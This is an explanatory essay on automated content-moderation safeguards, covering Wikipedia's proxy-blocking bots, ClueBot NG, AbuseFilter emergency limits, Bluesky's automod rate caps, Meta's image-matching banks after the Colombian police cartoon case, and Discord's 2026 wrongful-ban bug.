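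### An adminbot that blocks open proxies

An open proxy is a computer that passes on internet traffic for anyone. A website receives the proxy's address instead of the user's, so a blocked editor can return through one, and a single person can pose as several. Wikipedia's blocking policy allows administrators to block open proxies on sight.

Bots have blocked proxies since 2009, when ProcseeBot started. It blocked each proxy for two months, and its operator did not share the code, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pre-investigation*. In December 2019 an administrator, ST47, asked to run a second bot, ST47ProxyBot. ST47 (2019) argued that different bots would find different proxies because operators on different networks see different parts of the internet.

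The request covered three kinds of target, each with a different standard of proof. For an ordinary open proxy, the bot takes an address from a public list and tries to reach Wikipedia through it. If that works, the address is almost certainly an open proxy. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which also hide a user's address, are harder to test automatically, so the bot needs at least two more independent sources to agree with the list where it found the address.

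ST47 investigates companies that rent out servers, usually starting with one address that a spam program is abusing. ST47 looks up the other addresses the company uses for hosting, reviews the list and decides which ranges to block, and the bot then places the blocks. ST47 wrote that this part would never be fully automatic. As with a grant, a person starts by looking at a real case, but here the person also chooses every range, so the bot has no discretion over what counts as a match. This is much safer than an open-ended scope, but it saves less work.

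The request went almost four months without a trial. In March 2020, the day after another editor asked about the delay, a member of the Bot Approvals Group gave the bot administrator rights for a week and asked that it make at most ten blocks. ST47 was to post the results where other administrators would see them. These terms were very close to a grant, since they covered one kind of action and included a total cap, an expiry and a named person responsible for the bot.

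The bot made its ten blocks within five hours. Their length depended on how often Wikipedia had already blocked the address as a proxy.

| Earlier proxy blocks | Length of the new block | Blocks in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 3 |
| One | 2 months | 3 |
| Two | 1 year | 4 |

Blocks could last up to two years for addresses with still more earlier blocks. Longer blocks for previously blocked addresses make sense if the proxy has stayed open, but internet providers often reassign addresses, and the block then affects someone else. Four of the ten addresses seemed to belong to residential providers, and two of those four were blocked for a year. This count is rough because ST47 marked some of the providers with a question mark. The blocks also stopped people from editing through these addresses while logged in to a registered account.

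Wikipedia's open proxies policy recommends shorter blocks for addresses that are reassigned and says that administrators should lift a block once the proxy has closed. ST47 planned to have the bot retest addresses and unblock those that repeatedly tested as inactive, but had not yet built this feature. The bot could already extend a block that was about to expire if the proxy was still active. Renewing a block because of a new test is better than renewing it out of habit, but no person takes part in the renewal.

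ST47 expected a backlog at first and then about 100 logged actions a day. That is slow for Wikipedia, where a bot editing at the customary maximum rate would make 100 edits in five minutes. The length of the blocks matters more than the speed. If all 100 daily actions were new blocks, about 1,400 addresses would be blocked at any time with two-week blocks, and 36,500 with one-year blocks.

A trial of ten blocks also provides limited evidence of a bot's accuracy. Even if 26% of the bot's blocks were wrong, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all ten right. ST47 strengthened the evidence by publishing the reason for each block, such as a successful connection through the proxy, so reviewers could judge the method as well as the results.

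They could not see all of it, however. ST47 kept the code private to protect the bot's sources and testing methods, which proxy owners could otherwise learn to avoid. This is in some tension with Wikipedia's blocking policy, which generally requires administrators to justify a block with evidence that other administrators can examine. Letting any administrator inspect the code on request partly resolves the conflict, as does the comment that the bot attaches to each block, but the blocked person can see only the comment.

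Both English bots look for proxies before anybody has misused them. According to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, PxyBot on Japanese Wikipedia checks whether an IP address is a proxy only after it makes an edit. Waiting spares addresses that nobody would have used for vandalism, but it lets the first edit through. ST47 considered waiting impractical because websites advertise thousands of open proxies. A bot like PxyBot would also need special access on English Wikipedia today. Since 4 November 2025, the site has hidden unregistered editors' IP addresses from casual viewers, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page.

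### ClueBot NG and the price of catching vandalism

ClueBot NG has reverted vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. Deciding whether an edit is vandalism is much less clear-cut than deciding whether a proxy is open. The bot checks edits after they go live, whereas edit filters can stop an edit before the site saves it. Vandalism would stay up about twice as long on average without the bot, according to a 2013 estimate.

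The bot uses a neural network, a statistical model that its developers trained on past edits. The network scores each new edit for how likely it is to be vandalism. If the score passes a threshold, the bot restores the previous version and leaves the editor a warning. It cannot block accounts. After repeated warnings, it reports the account, and an administrator decides what to do.

The developers set a maximum false-positive rate, the share of constructive edits that the bot may wrongly treat as vandalism. They then use edits that people have already classified to find the score threshold that keeps the bot within that rate. Lowering the rate raises the threshold, so the bot misses more vandalism.

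During a trial of ClueBot NG in November 2010, an editor posted two good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. Crispy1989, one of the developers, replied in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), part of Wikipedia's bot approval requests, that some false positives were inevitable. The false positive rate was then 0.25%, which Crispy1989 said was generally accepted as reasonable for removing more than half of all vandalism. The bot's user page later gave a stricter setting of 0.1%, at which it catches about 40% of vandalism.

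The 0.25% is a share of constructive edits. People made almost 4.5 million edits a month on English Wikipedia in 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. In the last week of January 2026 they made about 700,000, or 100,000 a day, not counting new articles. The table shows what a bot would do with that many edits if it caught half of all vandalism and wrongly reverted 0.25% of everything else. The shares of vandalism in the table are invented.

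| Vandalism as a share of edits | Correct reverts a day | Wrong reverts a day | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 225 | 4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 238 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 245 | 20% |

With the stricter setting and 5% vandalism, the bot would make 2,000 correct reverts and 95 wrong ones a day. Compared with the looser setting, it would wrongly revert about 140 fewer constructive edits but leave 500 more acts of vandalism for people to find. ClueBot NG probably makes fewer wrong reverts than these figures suggest, because it also leaves most edits by established users alone.

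When the community accepts such a rate, it approves some mistakes in advance without knowing whose edits they will affect. No person confirms the reverts. This is easier to defend for reverts than it would be for blocks, because anyone can undo a revert with a click.

Recent measurements of such bots instead track the share of a bot's reverts that somebody other than the original editor later undid. The Wikimedia Foundation's comparison in early 2026 put this at 1.7% for the Romanian Wikipedia and 6.2% for the bot on Simple English Wikipedia, a small edition in plain language. The second figure is uncertain because it represents two reverts out of only about 32 that the bot made in the week the Foundation studied. The measure also misses mistakes that nobody corrected. The Foundation included ClueBot NG in its plans but had not yet published a result for it.

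The same comparison suggests that a threshold chosen for one wiki may not suit another. Using data from the Indonesian Wikipedia, the Foundation had estimated that Automoderator, its anti-vandalism tool, would have an error rate of about 1% at a certain score. At that score, the tool would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits on Simple English Wikipedia, though people and bots together had reverted only 509. A Foundation employee concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that site. A community that adopts a bot from elsewhere would do well to measure the bot's errors again before approving it.

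ClueBot NG includes a link for reporting false positives in the summary of every revert, so editors can complain without finding the operator. Volunteers review the reports, and the developers can use the confirmed mistakes to improve the model. Crispy1989 expected the strangest errors, in which an edit had no features of vandalism, to become very rare as the collection of examples grew.

An editor can also put the edit back. ClueBot NG normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, except on a short list of pages where it may do so repeatedly. This limit keeps the bot and a newcomer who has done nothing wrong from reverting each other endlessly. A vandal can exploit it by making the same edit twice, and a person then has to intervene.

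## Automatic limits on enforcement at Wikipedia and Bluesky

ClueBot NG's once-a-day rule limits one bot on one page. Wikipedia's software also has a general limit for *edit filters*, which can refuse edits and block accounts without human review. A filter loses some of its powers if it matches more than 5% of the actions it checks. The social network Bluesky has published moderation software with a fixed limit of 200 takedowns a day. Both limits are based on how often the software acts, which is easy to measure, rather than on how often it is wrong.

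### How an edit filter loses its powers

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, has an extension called AbuseFilter that lets trusted users write filters. Each filter has a condition and one or more actions. The condition might be that the account has made fewer than 500 edits and that the new text contains a certain insult. MediaWiki checks every edit against the filters before saving it, and it also checks some other operations, such as creating an account.

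When an edit matches a filter, the filter can tag it for other editors to find, warn the editor, or refuse to save the edit. It can also block the account, block a range of IP addresses, remove the user's special rights, or hold back the rights that new accounts normally gain automatically. By default, MediaWiki treats these last four actions as "restricted", and a user needs an extra permission to write filters that use them.

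The emergency limit applies only to restricted actions. A filter loses them if someone has changed the filter within the past day and its matches pass two thresholds. With *m* matches among *N* actions checked, the default thresholds are:

m > 2 and m / N > 0.05

A filter that matches four of 60 actions (6.7%) loses its restricted actions, while one that matches four of 100 (4%) keeps them. The minimum count matters on quiet wikis, where a single match among the first ten edits would already be 10%.

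Wikimedia's *EmergencyWatcher*, the part of AbuseFilter that applies the limit, marks the filter in its database and sends a notification. As of May 2026, a note in the code still listed logging these events as work to be done. The check covers only a wiki's own filters, not global ones, which apply across several wikis.

The one-day window makes sense because filters often go wrong just after somebody changes them. But a filter can also start matching honest edits months after its last change. For example, it might block a phrase that vandals often use, which then becomes the title of a hit song. The emergency limit would not apply because nobody had changed the filter recently.

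### Three weeks without new editors

*Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (2017), a bug report filed that August on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' issue tracker, describes a filter on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia that was matching 12% of actions. The filter's settings page displayed a warning that the software had disabled it as a safety measure, but it was still refusing edits every minute. Nobody with fewer than 500 edits could edit the wiki, and new and unregistered users had reportedly made no edits since 22 July, about three weeks before the report.

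A stray vertical bar had caused the matches. The filter searched for a list of alternatives separated by bars, as in "cat|dog", which finds either word. This list began with a bar, so its first alternative was empty. An empty alternative matches any text, so the filter matched every edit by a newer user.

The emergency limit detected the problem and worked as its developers intended. It disables blocking and the other restricted actions, but refusing an edit is not a restricted action by default, so the limit did not stop the refusals that were causing the damage.

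The people affected could not easily complain. The filter rejected their edits on talk pages, on their own user pages and in the sandbox, where newcomers practise. It also stopped MediaWiki from automatically creating local accounts for users of other Wikimedia wikis, so the person who reported the fault could not log in. Blocking any one of these users would have been harsher, but rejecting every edit from every newcomer had much the same effect.

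Another weakness is that the 12% figure is a share of all the actions the filter checked, including those of established editors, whom it left alone. On a wiki where newcomers made only 4% of edits, the same faulty filter could have shut out every newcomer and stayed under the 5% threshold. The software would have to calculate the share separately for new accounts to catch that.

### What Wikimedia changed afterwards

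The misleading warning dated back to at least 2013, when a user of the Portuguese Wikipedia found it on a filter whose statistics showed only two matches in 3,518 actions, or 0.06%. The discussion in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AbuseFilter throttled filter error message is confusing* eventually explained the mismatch. Once the software marks a filter, the mark stays until someone edits the filter, while the statistics keep changing.

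The developers rewrote the warning to list the actions that would no longer run, but did not change what the limit does. One participant argued that refusals should count as restricted actions on all wikis, and another opened a separate ticket to review the default settings. The developer who wrote the new warning thought the software should disable harmful filters completely, but considered this outside the ticket's scope.

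The default list still does not include refusals. In a later Wikimedia Phabricator ticket, *'High rate of matches' notification is confusingly worded*, a user did not understand a notice that a filter had a high rate of matches "but no actions were automatically disabled". Someone explained that warnings and refusals continue after a filter exceeds the limit. So with the default settings, a filter like the one from 2017 would keep refusing edits, though its settings page would be less misleading.

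A wiki can add refusals to its list of restricted actions, but the same list also determines who may write which filters, so the change would stop some volunteers from writing filters that refuse edits. Two separate lists would solve this. MediaWiki could also turn refusals into warnings when the limit takes effect, so that people could read the warning and save their edit anyway. The newcomers of 2017 could then have kept editing, but vandals could also have ignored the warning and saved their edits.

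Any edit to a restricted filter restores its powers. On the Portuguese Wikipedia, the warning disappeared after a user changed the filter, although nobody had yet worked out why it was there. In the later discussion, one person worried that an easier way to lift the restriction would encourage people to restore filters without repairing them. The present method does little to prevent that, since a person can save a trivial change without looking at any of the edits the filter matched.

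### Where to set the thresholds

Wikis have also disagreed about the minimum count. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Emergency disable action count may be too low* describes filters losing their powers almost at random. The software used to reset its statistics to zero after a certain number of actions, so a few matches soon after a reset could exceed 5%. One contributor raised the minimum from two to ten on their own wiki and suggested five as a possible default. Wikimedia now keeps separate statistics for the emergency limit, but the ticket about the minimum was still open in April 2024.

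According to Wikimedia Phabricator, volunteers at Wikimedia Commons, the media library that Wikipedia's language editions share, asked to raise the minimum from five to 25 because they ran several busy filters against vandalism and copyright violations, and the developers agreed. In a 2015 Phabricator discussion of a Commons filter, someone asked whether a short spike above 5% was really an emergency.

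With a minimum count *c* and a share *s*, a filter can make at most the larger of *c* and *sN* matches without tripping the limit. The table compares this maximum with a fixed cap of 200 a day, the number in Bluesky's software, assuming that matches arrive evenly through the day.

| Actions checked in a day | Allowed by the default limit (2 and 5%) | Allowed with a minimum of 25 | Allowed by a fixed cap of 200 |
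|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 |

English Wikipedia, with roughly 100,000 edits a day, belongs in the last row. A newly changed filter there could wrongly block thousands of people in a day without reaching the 5% limit, whatever the minimum count. On a wiki with 100 edits a day, a fixed cap of 200 would never apply, so a broken filter could stop all editing. A percentage limit scales with the site, but so does the number of people it leaves unprotected. A fixed cap limits the damage to the same number on every site, but someone has to reset it whenever the site grows.

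Vandals could also exploit the limit on Wikipedia. If a filter has checked fewer than 60 actions since its last change, three matches are enough to trip the default limit. A vandal could use three throwaway accounts to trip the limit on a new filter and then carry on with a fourth, which the filter could no longer block. The ticket about the minimum count includes a proposal to count affected users instead of matches, so that one person could not trip the limit alone. That would stop a vandal with a single account, but a vandal with several accounts would still be counted as several users.

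### Bluesky's published rules engine

Bluesky's automod is a *rules engine*, a program that runs a set of rules on each new event, such as a post or a change of username. The introduction to its code, *indigo/automod*, describes it as a way to support human moderators. Despite its name, it is not connected to Reddit's AutoModerator.

An engineer writes each rule as a short piece of code. The rule can label a post or account, and Bluesky's app can use that label to hide the content or put a warning on it. The rule can also add a private flag, report something to the human moderators, or take down a post or an account.

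Bluesky's *HOWTO*, a guide for people who write these rules, recommends giving a new rule its powers gradually. The rule should first run on live posts from the whole network but only set a flag or write to a log, while its author watches for false positives and adjusts it. Then it may send reports to moderators. Only after that should it label or take down content, preferably while also reporting each case so that a person can check it. This process resembles the dry run of a Wikipedia adminbot but covers far more cases than a trial of ten blocks. It does not include the confirmation that opens a grant.

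The engine's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for software written in the programming language Go, lists these limits in a version from February 2025:

| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Takedowns by all rules together | 200 a day |
| Reports to moderators by all rules together | 2,000 a day |
| Reports on one account for the same reason | One a day |

The code labels the first two limits "circuit breaker", but they work as rate caps, responding only to the number of actions. The cap on reports protects moderators' time, since a faulty rule that reported every post would otherwise bury the reports that matter. The limit on repeat reports also protects their time, since moderators need only one report about an account that posts the same advertisement fifty times.

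This version does not cap labels or private flags. MediaWiki's limit has the same weakness, since it covers only the actions that sound most severe. A mistaken rule could label every new post on the network as spam, and many users would stop seeing those posts even though the engine had taken none down.

These caps apply to each calendar day, and the engine's count restarts at zero at midnight. A faulty rule could therefore take down 200 posts just before midnight and another 200 just after. A cap on any 24-hour period would avoid this, but the engine would have to store the time of each takedown.

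### Takedowns above the cap

A test in a later copy of the code indicates that Bluesky's developers wanted the engine, once it reaches its cap on takedowns, to leave any further posts up and not refer them to a moderator. The test sets up a rule that takes down every post, then submits twice as many posts as the cap allows, each from a different account. It passes only if the engine counts only as many takedowns as the cap permits and files no reports.

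The test is weak evidence that the engine behaves this way. In the same copy, each installation can now set its own cap, but the code that prepares Bluesky's tests never gives the cap a value, and Go treats an unset number as zero. The test submits twice as many posts as the cap, so it would submit zero posts, find zero takedowns, and pass without having checked anything.

If the engine does drop surplus takedowns, whether moderators find out depends largely on how each rule is written. A rule that only takes posts down would leave no trace of the surplus in the moderators' queue. A rule that also reports the posts, as the guide recommends, should still alert moderators until the separate cap of 2,000 reports is reached. It would be safer for the engine to turn every surplus takedown into a report automatically, because a rule's author can forget to ask for one.

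The engine also might not catch up the next day. According to Bluesky's *hepa (indigo edition)*, the program that feeds posts to the engine cannot yet go back over older material. The new day's allowance would go to new posts, and posts left over from the day before would stay up until a user reported them or their authors set off another rule.

According to the same description, Bluesky itself runs a similar but private version "to protect methods and mechanisms". Its limits may have been quite different from the published ones. As with ST47's private code, secrecy makes the software harder to evade because spammers cannot tell how many posts would use up the cap. But it also prevents users from checking whether any limit protects them.

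### How 200 a day compares with Bluesky's size

The published cap is small compared with Bluesky's total enforcement. Bluesky (2026) reported 2,446,334 takedowns of accounts and content in 2025, about 6,700 a day. At 200 a day, the engine could have made at most 73,000 of them, or 3%. Bluesky does not divide the total into automated and human takedowns. If software made more than 3%, either the private version had a higher cap or other automated systems made the additional takedowns.

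Automated systems also flagged 2.54 million possible violations in 2025, nearly 7,000 a day. That daily rate is over three times the published cap on reports, although some flags led to action without a moderator's review.

Wikipedia's 5% limit would be useless on Bluesky. Bluesky's users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or 3.9 million a day, so a 5% limit would allow more than 190,000 takedowns daily. It would not stop any plausible fault until the damage was enormous. A percentage limit can work on a large network only if it is much smaller, or if it is measured against something narrower than all posts, such as the number of posts a rule usually matches.

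Bluesky has since replaced automod. According to ROOST (2026), an organisation that develops open-source safety tools, Bluesky now uses ROOST's rules engine, Osprey, which handles more than 45 million events and 100,000 enforcement actions a day. ROOST does not break down these actions by type, but many are probably labels. Bluesky applied an average of 45,000 labels a day in 2025. ROOST does not mention a daily cap in its account of the change.

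The change also made new rules easier to introduce. With automod, an analyst who spotted a new kind of spam had to ask an engineer to change the code. Osprey lets analysts write rules themselves, and their output has risen from 13 rules a month to 22. One of these rules labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country that Bluesky considers high-risk and uses a web domain known for T-shirt spam. The rule is about 20 lines long, so a colleague can read it to see what it covers. Writing rules without an engineer helps moderators respond to attacks faster, but it also removes a chance for the engineer to notice a mistake.

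### Slow errors and sudden attacks

If one of Bluesky's rules wrongly took down 50 accounts a day, the published cap would never stop it, and 1,500 people would lose their accounts in thirty days. These mistakes would be serious because Bluesky's automated takedowns are nearly always permanent, so people wrongly removed would have to appeal rather than wait for a suspension to end. Bluesky reserves automated takedowns for cases where it considers the evidence very strong. Nearly all of its 13,192 temporary suspensions in 2025 involved a human decision.

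Human moderators review every appeal at Bluesky, and 267,509 users submitted at least one in 2025. Bluesky takes this relatively low number as a sign that most decisions go unchallenged, but unchallenged decisions can still be wrong. Users can appeal account suspensions in the app but have to send an email to contest the takedown of a post. If enough people appeal, a breaker that reacts to successful appeals, as Meta's does, would detect a slow error better than either of the limits described here.

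A sudden attack causes the opposite problem. If spammers open a thousand accounts in an hour, a good rule will match as many times as a broken rule that matches everyone, so the number of matches cannot distinguish them. The volunteers on Commons raised their minimum count because their filters matched the most when they were most useful. A higher minimum keeps a filter running during an attack, but it also gives a broken filter longer to do harm.

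An attacker could also exploit Bluesky's published cap, because all rules share the same 200 daily takedowns. Someone could use up the limit early in the day by posting 200 obvious advertisements. A rule for removing death threats or links to stolen passwords could then take nothing down until midnight. MediaWiki avoids this by judging each filter separately, and giving each grant its own total cap would also avoid it. If the site also wants an overall cap, it could reserve part of it for the most serious violations.

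The two systems also restart differently. MediaWiki leaves a filter without its restricted actions until a person edits it, while Bluesky's published engine resets its allowance every day, whether or not anyone has found out why it reached the cap. A daily cap therefore slows a fault, but stopping it requires something else. If a broken rule hit the cap on a Friday evening and nobody looked at it until Monday morning, it could take down 800 posts or accounts in four calendar days.

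Another Bluesky measure handles this conflict better. During large spam attacks, its software automatically puts a temporary "needs-review" label on suspicious accounts, which holds them until moderators have time to decide. It labelled 370,140 accounts this way in 2025, about a thousand a day on average and presumably many more during an attack. Because moderators can easily remove a mistaken label, the software can act on many accounts before anyone knows whether the cause is an attack or a software error. Moderators then have to work through the queue, because innocent users stay labelled until someone reviews them.

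## Image matching at Meta and Discord

Meta and Discord have both used image matching, in which software looks for copies of pictures that the platform already considers harmful. In 2022, Meta's software repeatedly removed a political cartoon because of one wrong decision about it. Bluesky's "needs-review" label keeps a suspicious account on hold until a moderator makes a decision. Discord intended something similar for people who upload suspicious images, but in 2026 a bug banned more than 8,000 of them instead.

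### How image fingerprints work

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights organisation, described the usual method of matching images in a submission about the Meta case. The platform first identifies a harmful image, for example through a user's report. A function called a *perceptual hash* then turns the image into a short code. The platform runs the same function on each upload and compares the new code with those it has stored.

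Perceptual hashes can recognise a picture even if someone has altered it slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to eight rows of eight grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is lighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. The result is a code of 64 digits. To compare two codes, *a* and *b*, the software counts the positions where they differ:

d(a, b) = number of positions i where aᵢ ≠ bᵢ

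The pictures match if this number is no higher than a threshold, *t*. A small watermark might change three of the 64 digits, so a threshold of 0 would miss the altered copy and a threshold of 4 would catch it. Text across the middle of the picture would probably change many more digits, so matching that copy would require a higher threshold.

A higher threshold also produces more false matches. Suppose a platform has stored 1,000 harmful images and receives a million unrelated pictures a day, which makes a billion comparisons. If the codes were random, chance alone would produce these matches:

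| Threshold (digits that may differ) | Chance that two unrelated codes match | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 18 billion billion | Practically none |
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | One every 74 years |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | Two a week |
| 12 | 1 in 4.4 million | 230 a day |
| 16 | 1 in 26,000 | 39,000 a day |

Real pictures produce more false matches than this because their codes are far from random. Many photographs have a light sky above a dark ground, and simple patterns have even more in common. With the method above, any chessboard that exactly fills the picture produces one of only two codes, depending on which corners are light. If a harmful image had a code similar to one of these, the software would flag every chessboard with that code.

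Unlike the statistical models that Bluesky and Wikipedia use to score new posts, matching can only detect images that someone has already stored. Each match can therefore be traced to a particular image and, if the platform keeps good records, to the person who approved it, which makes matching much like a grant.

A fingerprint covers only the picture, not the post around it. A photograph of a massacre may be propaganda in one post and news reporting in another. This matters less for images of child sexual abuse, which are generally illegal whoever shares them, and matching has worked relatively well there. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended that Meta remove matches automatically only if the content breaks its rules in every context, and send the rest to a human moderator.

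### Meta's image banks

Meta stores image fingerprints in collections called Media Matching Service banks. Each bank corresponds to one of the company's policies or part of one. When reviewers find an image that belongs in a bank, Meta's software computes its fingerprint and adds it to the bank. Depending on the bank, the software may then delete matching posts, cover them with a warning, or leave them alone because reviewers have already found the image harmless.

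Some banks apply only to new uploads, while others also apply to posts already on the site. Searching old posts makes a wrong entry much more harmful, because the software can remove copies posted over years before the first appeal. The grant on the music forum avoided this risk by covering only new posts.

A bank entry, like a grant, has a confirmed case, an action and a scope. However, the Oversight Board's account of how Meta explained the banks includes no limit on how many posts one entry could remove and no expiry date for entries. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not.

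### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers kicking a person on the ground and beating them with batons. The words on the crest meant "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the comment in January 2022, when it had three views and no complaints.

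According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and the software removed the comment as a match. The comment was 16 months old when Meta removed it, but the Board did not say when the cartoon was added to the bank, so the entry may have been much newer.

The user appealed and lost. Meta dropped its claim that the cartoon supported a dangerous organisation but decided that it broke the rules on inciting violence. After the Board chose the case, Meta accepted that both decisions were wrong and restored the comment, about a month after removing it.

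Users appealed 215 removals of the same cartoon, and Meta's reviewers upheld 210 of those appeals, or 98%. The appeal by the person whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five that failed. Each successful appeal restored only one copy, while the cartoon stayed in the bank and the software kept treating it as a violation. Meta removed the entry only after the Board took the case. It then restored all the other copies and cancelled the penalties against the people who had posted them.

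Meta told the Board the total number of removals but refused to let it publish the figure, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board described the number as significant and the removals as "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size. If one in ten people appealed, as in the music forum example, there would have been about 2,150 removals, but the true appeal rate could be much higher or lower.

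Meta already had safeguards against this kind of mistake. It told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter a bank under its policy on dangerous organisations. It did not explain how one reviewer's mistake got through. The process may have failed, or a second reviewer may have made the same mistake. The user's failed appeal shows that more than one reviewer could misjudge the cartoon, which is a reason to doubt that a second opinion is always an independent check.

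Meta also had software that looked for entries with many successful appeals. It sent an alert to an engineering team at around the time Meta removed the comment, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for checking it. The alert did not pause the removals, so the mistake continued while the alert went unanswered.

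### Three recommendations

The Board asked for changes to the banks as well as to the decision about one cartoon. Meta replied to each recommendation in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page it last updated in June 2023.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Reassess images in the banks if people often appeal their removal and often succeed | Accepted in part, with a gradual introduction because different teams run different banks |
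| Limit the time between flagging a suspect entry and removing it, and show the Board data on progress | Accepted in part, with separate time limits for each bank |
| Publish how often harmless content enters the banks by mistake, broken down by policy | Declined, with a promise of broader accuracy figures |

In reply to the first recommendation, Meta said it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses enforcement on a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Reviewers then look at the entry again and decide whether to remove it. Harmless images can go into an "ignore" bank, which prevents a repeat of the same mistake.

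Meta did not publish the number or ratio that trips the breaker, but a low number would have been enough for the cartoon. Across all platforms, about 30% of internal appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act succeed. If appeals against a correct entry succeeded at that rate, independently of one another, the chance of the first five all succeeding would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so five successes in a row would be strong evidence of a bad entry. A breaker set to trip after five successes in a row would very likely have tripped within the first ten or so of the 215 appeals.

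An appeals breaker is also hard for an attacker to exploit. A group that wants to keep a propaganda image online can submit hundreds of appeals, but the breaker counts only those that a reviewer upholds. However, it depends on people appealing and on reviewers deciding quickly.

In response to the second recommendation, Meta said that for some established banks, its teams already identified cases with high appeal rates within 48 hours. That would have been far quicker than the month in which nobody dealt with the cartoon. But identifying a case is only the first step, and the Board had asked for a limit on the total time taken to restore harmless content.

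Meta's least convincing reply is its refusal of the third recommendation. It argued that error rates for individual banks would confuse people, because a later stage of moderation may correct an error from an earlier one. In the cartoon's case, appeals corrected 210 of the removals, but the bad entry stayed in the bank. The rate of uncorrected removals could therefore be low even if the banks held many such entries. Meta could have published both this rate and the error rates for individual banks, and explained the difference.

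The Oversight Board later listed the first two recommendations under "progress reported" and the third as one that Meta had "omitted, declined or reframed".

### What Meta has changed since

In its May 2023 update, Meta (2023) reported that some banks now required at least three reviewers to agree on the violation before an image could be added. Some teams also checked successful appeals by hand for groups of wrongly banked images. Meta planned to automate that work within the year so that it could remove entries sooner after a successful appeal. It also occasionally cleaned up whole banks and used alerts to flag newly added images that matched an unusual number of posts.

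These alerts still relied on someone responding. By February 2025, Meta had introduced a tool that holds further action on content when an entry produces a sudden spike in matches. The hold lasts until reviewers have checked the content, which they are expected to do within 36 hours. A wrong entry therefore stops causing removals while it waits for review, unlike in 2022.

In March 2026, Meta declared the second recommendation complete. If reviewers miss their deadline after a spike, the software now permanently suspends enforcement of that entry. The software therefore loses its permission to act when reviewers don't respond, just as a grant lapses unless a moderator renews it. If the cartoon had caused a spike under these rules and reviewers hadn't answered the alert, the software would have stopped the removals.

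But the new rule, like the limits at Wikipedia and Bluesky, can miss an error that builds up slowly, because it responds only to the number of matches. Meta did not mention the appeals breaker in its 2025 and 2026 updates on this recommendation.

Rapid copying also causes spikes when the entry is correct. After a terrorist attack, thousands of people may upload the killer's video within hours. A pause would let copies through just when matching is most useful, and supporters of the killer could try to trigger one by uploading the video many times. The volunteers at Wikimedia Commons had the same difficulty with their edit filters. Meta's published summary does not explain whether the most serious kinds of content are exempt. A safer pause might hide the matching posts until a reviewer has looked at the entry, although this would also keep harmless posts hidden during the wait.

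Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well the system works. The Board had asked Meta to tell it the target time and provide a year of data on whether Meta met the target. Meta reports that it confidentially gave the Board its finished guidance on reviewing spikes, but does not mention the data. Removing a bad entry prevents further mistakes, but people also need back the posts they have already lost. Meta does not explain in its summary whether reviewers restore the posts that an entry removed before the pause.

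The closest public measure is Meta's estimate of mistakes across all its moderation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the mistake rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Because the estimate combines all types of enforcement, it doesn't show how many bank entries are wrong.

Bugs can also cause matching errors even when every entry is correct. In its report for the first quarter of 2022, Meta disclosed that it had restored more than 413,000 items after a fault in its matching software, as the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out. More reviewers would not have prevented those errors or Discord's.

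### Discord's wrongful bans

In early July 2026, Discord users began reporting that the company had banned them for posting harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and the inventory screen in the game Minecraft. One user claimed that Discord's AI moderation treated any square grid as malicious.

Discord says it compares uploads with known harmful material, and acknowledges that similarity matching can produce false positives (GMX, *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, 2026). When the software finds a match, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads while a member of the safety team reviews the image, and the pause should end if the image is harmless.

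The bug caused the software to ban accounts instead of pausing their uploads. It also stopped bans from ending automatically, so they remained in force even after reviewers cleared the accounts. The false matches started the problem, but they would have caused only short interruptions if the rest of the system had worked.

Discord's reported totals differ slightly. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, its chief technology officer, wrote that the bug had wrongly banned about 200 users over grid-like images that weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, or about 8,200 in all. Discord's support account reported about 8,200 from May to the previous week, "plus the 200 more this past weekend", or about 8,400 in all. The support account may have counted the 200 twice, or Vishnevskiy may have rounded 8,200 down to 8,000. The best estimate is between 8,200 and 8,400 accounts.

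According to both statements, the grid pictures caused only a small part of the problem. The bug had been banning people over other images for weeks before complaints about grids drew attention to it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgement to Tuesday 7 July, so the weekend in question was probably 4 and 5 July.

Discord announced that it had lifted all the bans, but users attached a correction to its post on X disputing this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). Discord invited anyone who still had trouble to reply or contact its support team.

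The bug banned at most about 0.004% of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, so a limit based on the share of users would not have detected it. It banned an average of roughly 125 to 235 accounts a day, depending on when in May it began. A fixed cap like Bluesky's published limit of 200 takedowns a day would therefore have prevented few of these bans, if any.

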